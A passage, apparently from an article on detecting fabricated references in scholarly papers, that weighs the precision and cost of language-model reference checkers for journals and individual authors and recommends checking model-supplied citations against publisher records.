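Better training of language models would help journals, but it would make each flag less reliable. If the share of fabricated references in submissions fell from 2% to 1%, the precision of the two-stage design would fall from 35% to 21%, and the number of flags would fall by only about a sixth. Journals will therefore need more accurate checkers as models improve, or they will spend most of their review time on genuine references.

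An individual author can accept many more false alarms. If a paper has 42 references, all genuine, Opus 4.7 would wrongly flag about six of them. The check costs about 20 cents to run, and sorting out the flagged references takes half an hour. Missing a fabricated reference could lead to a rejection or a ban, so a high detection rate is worth the extra work. Using a smaller model to save money is a poor choice here, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly flagged 44% of genuine references in HALLMARK.

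The author should also open every reference a language model supplied, even if no checker flagged it, and replace the model's entry with the record from the publisher or a library catalogue. This corrects invented coauthors, which many checkers miss. Reading the relevant passage is the only way to find out whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it.
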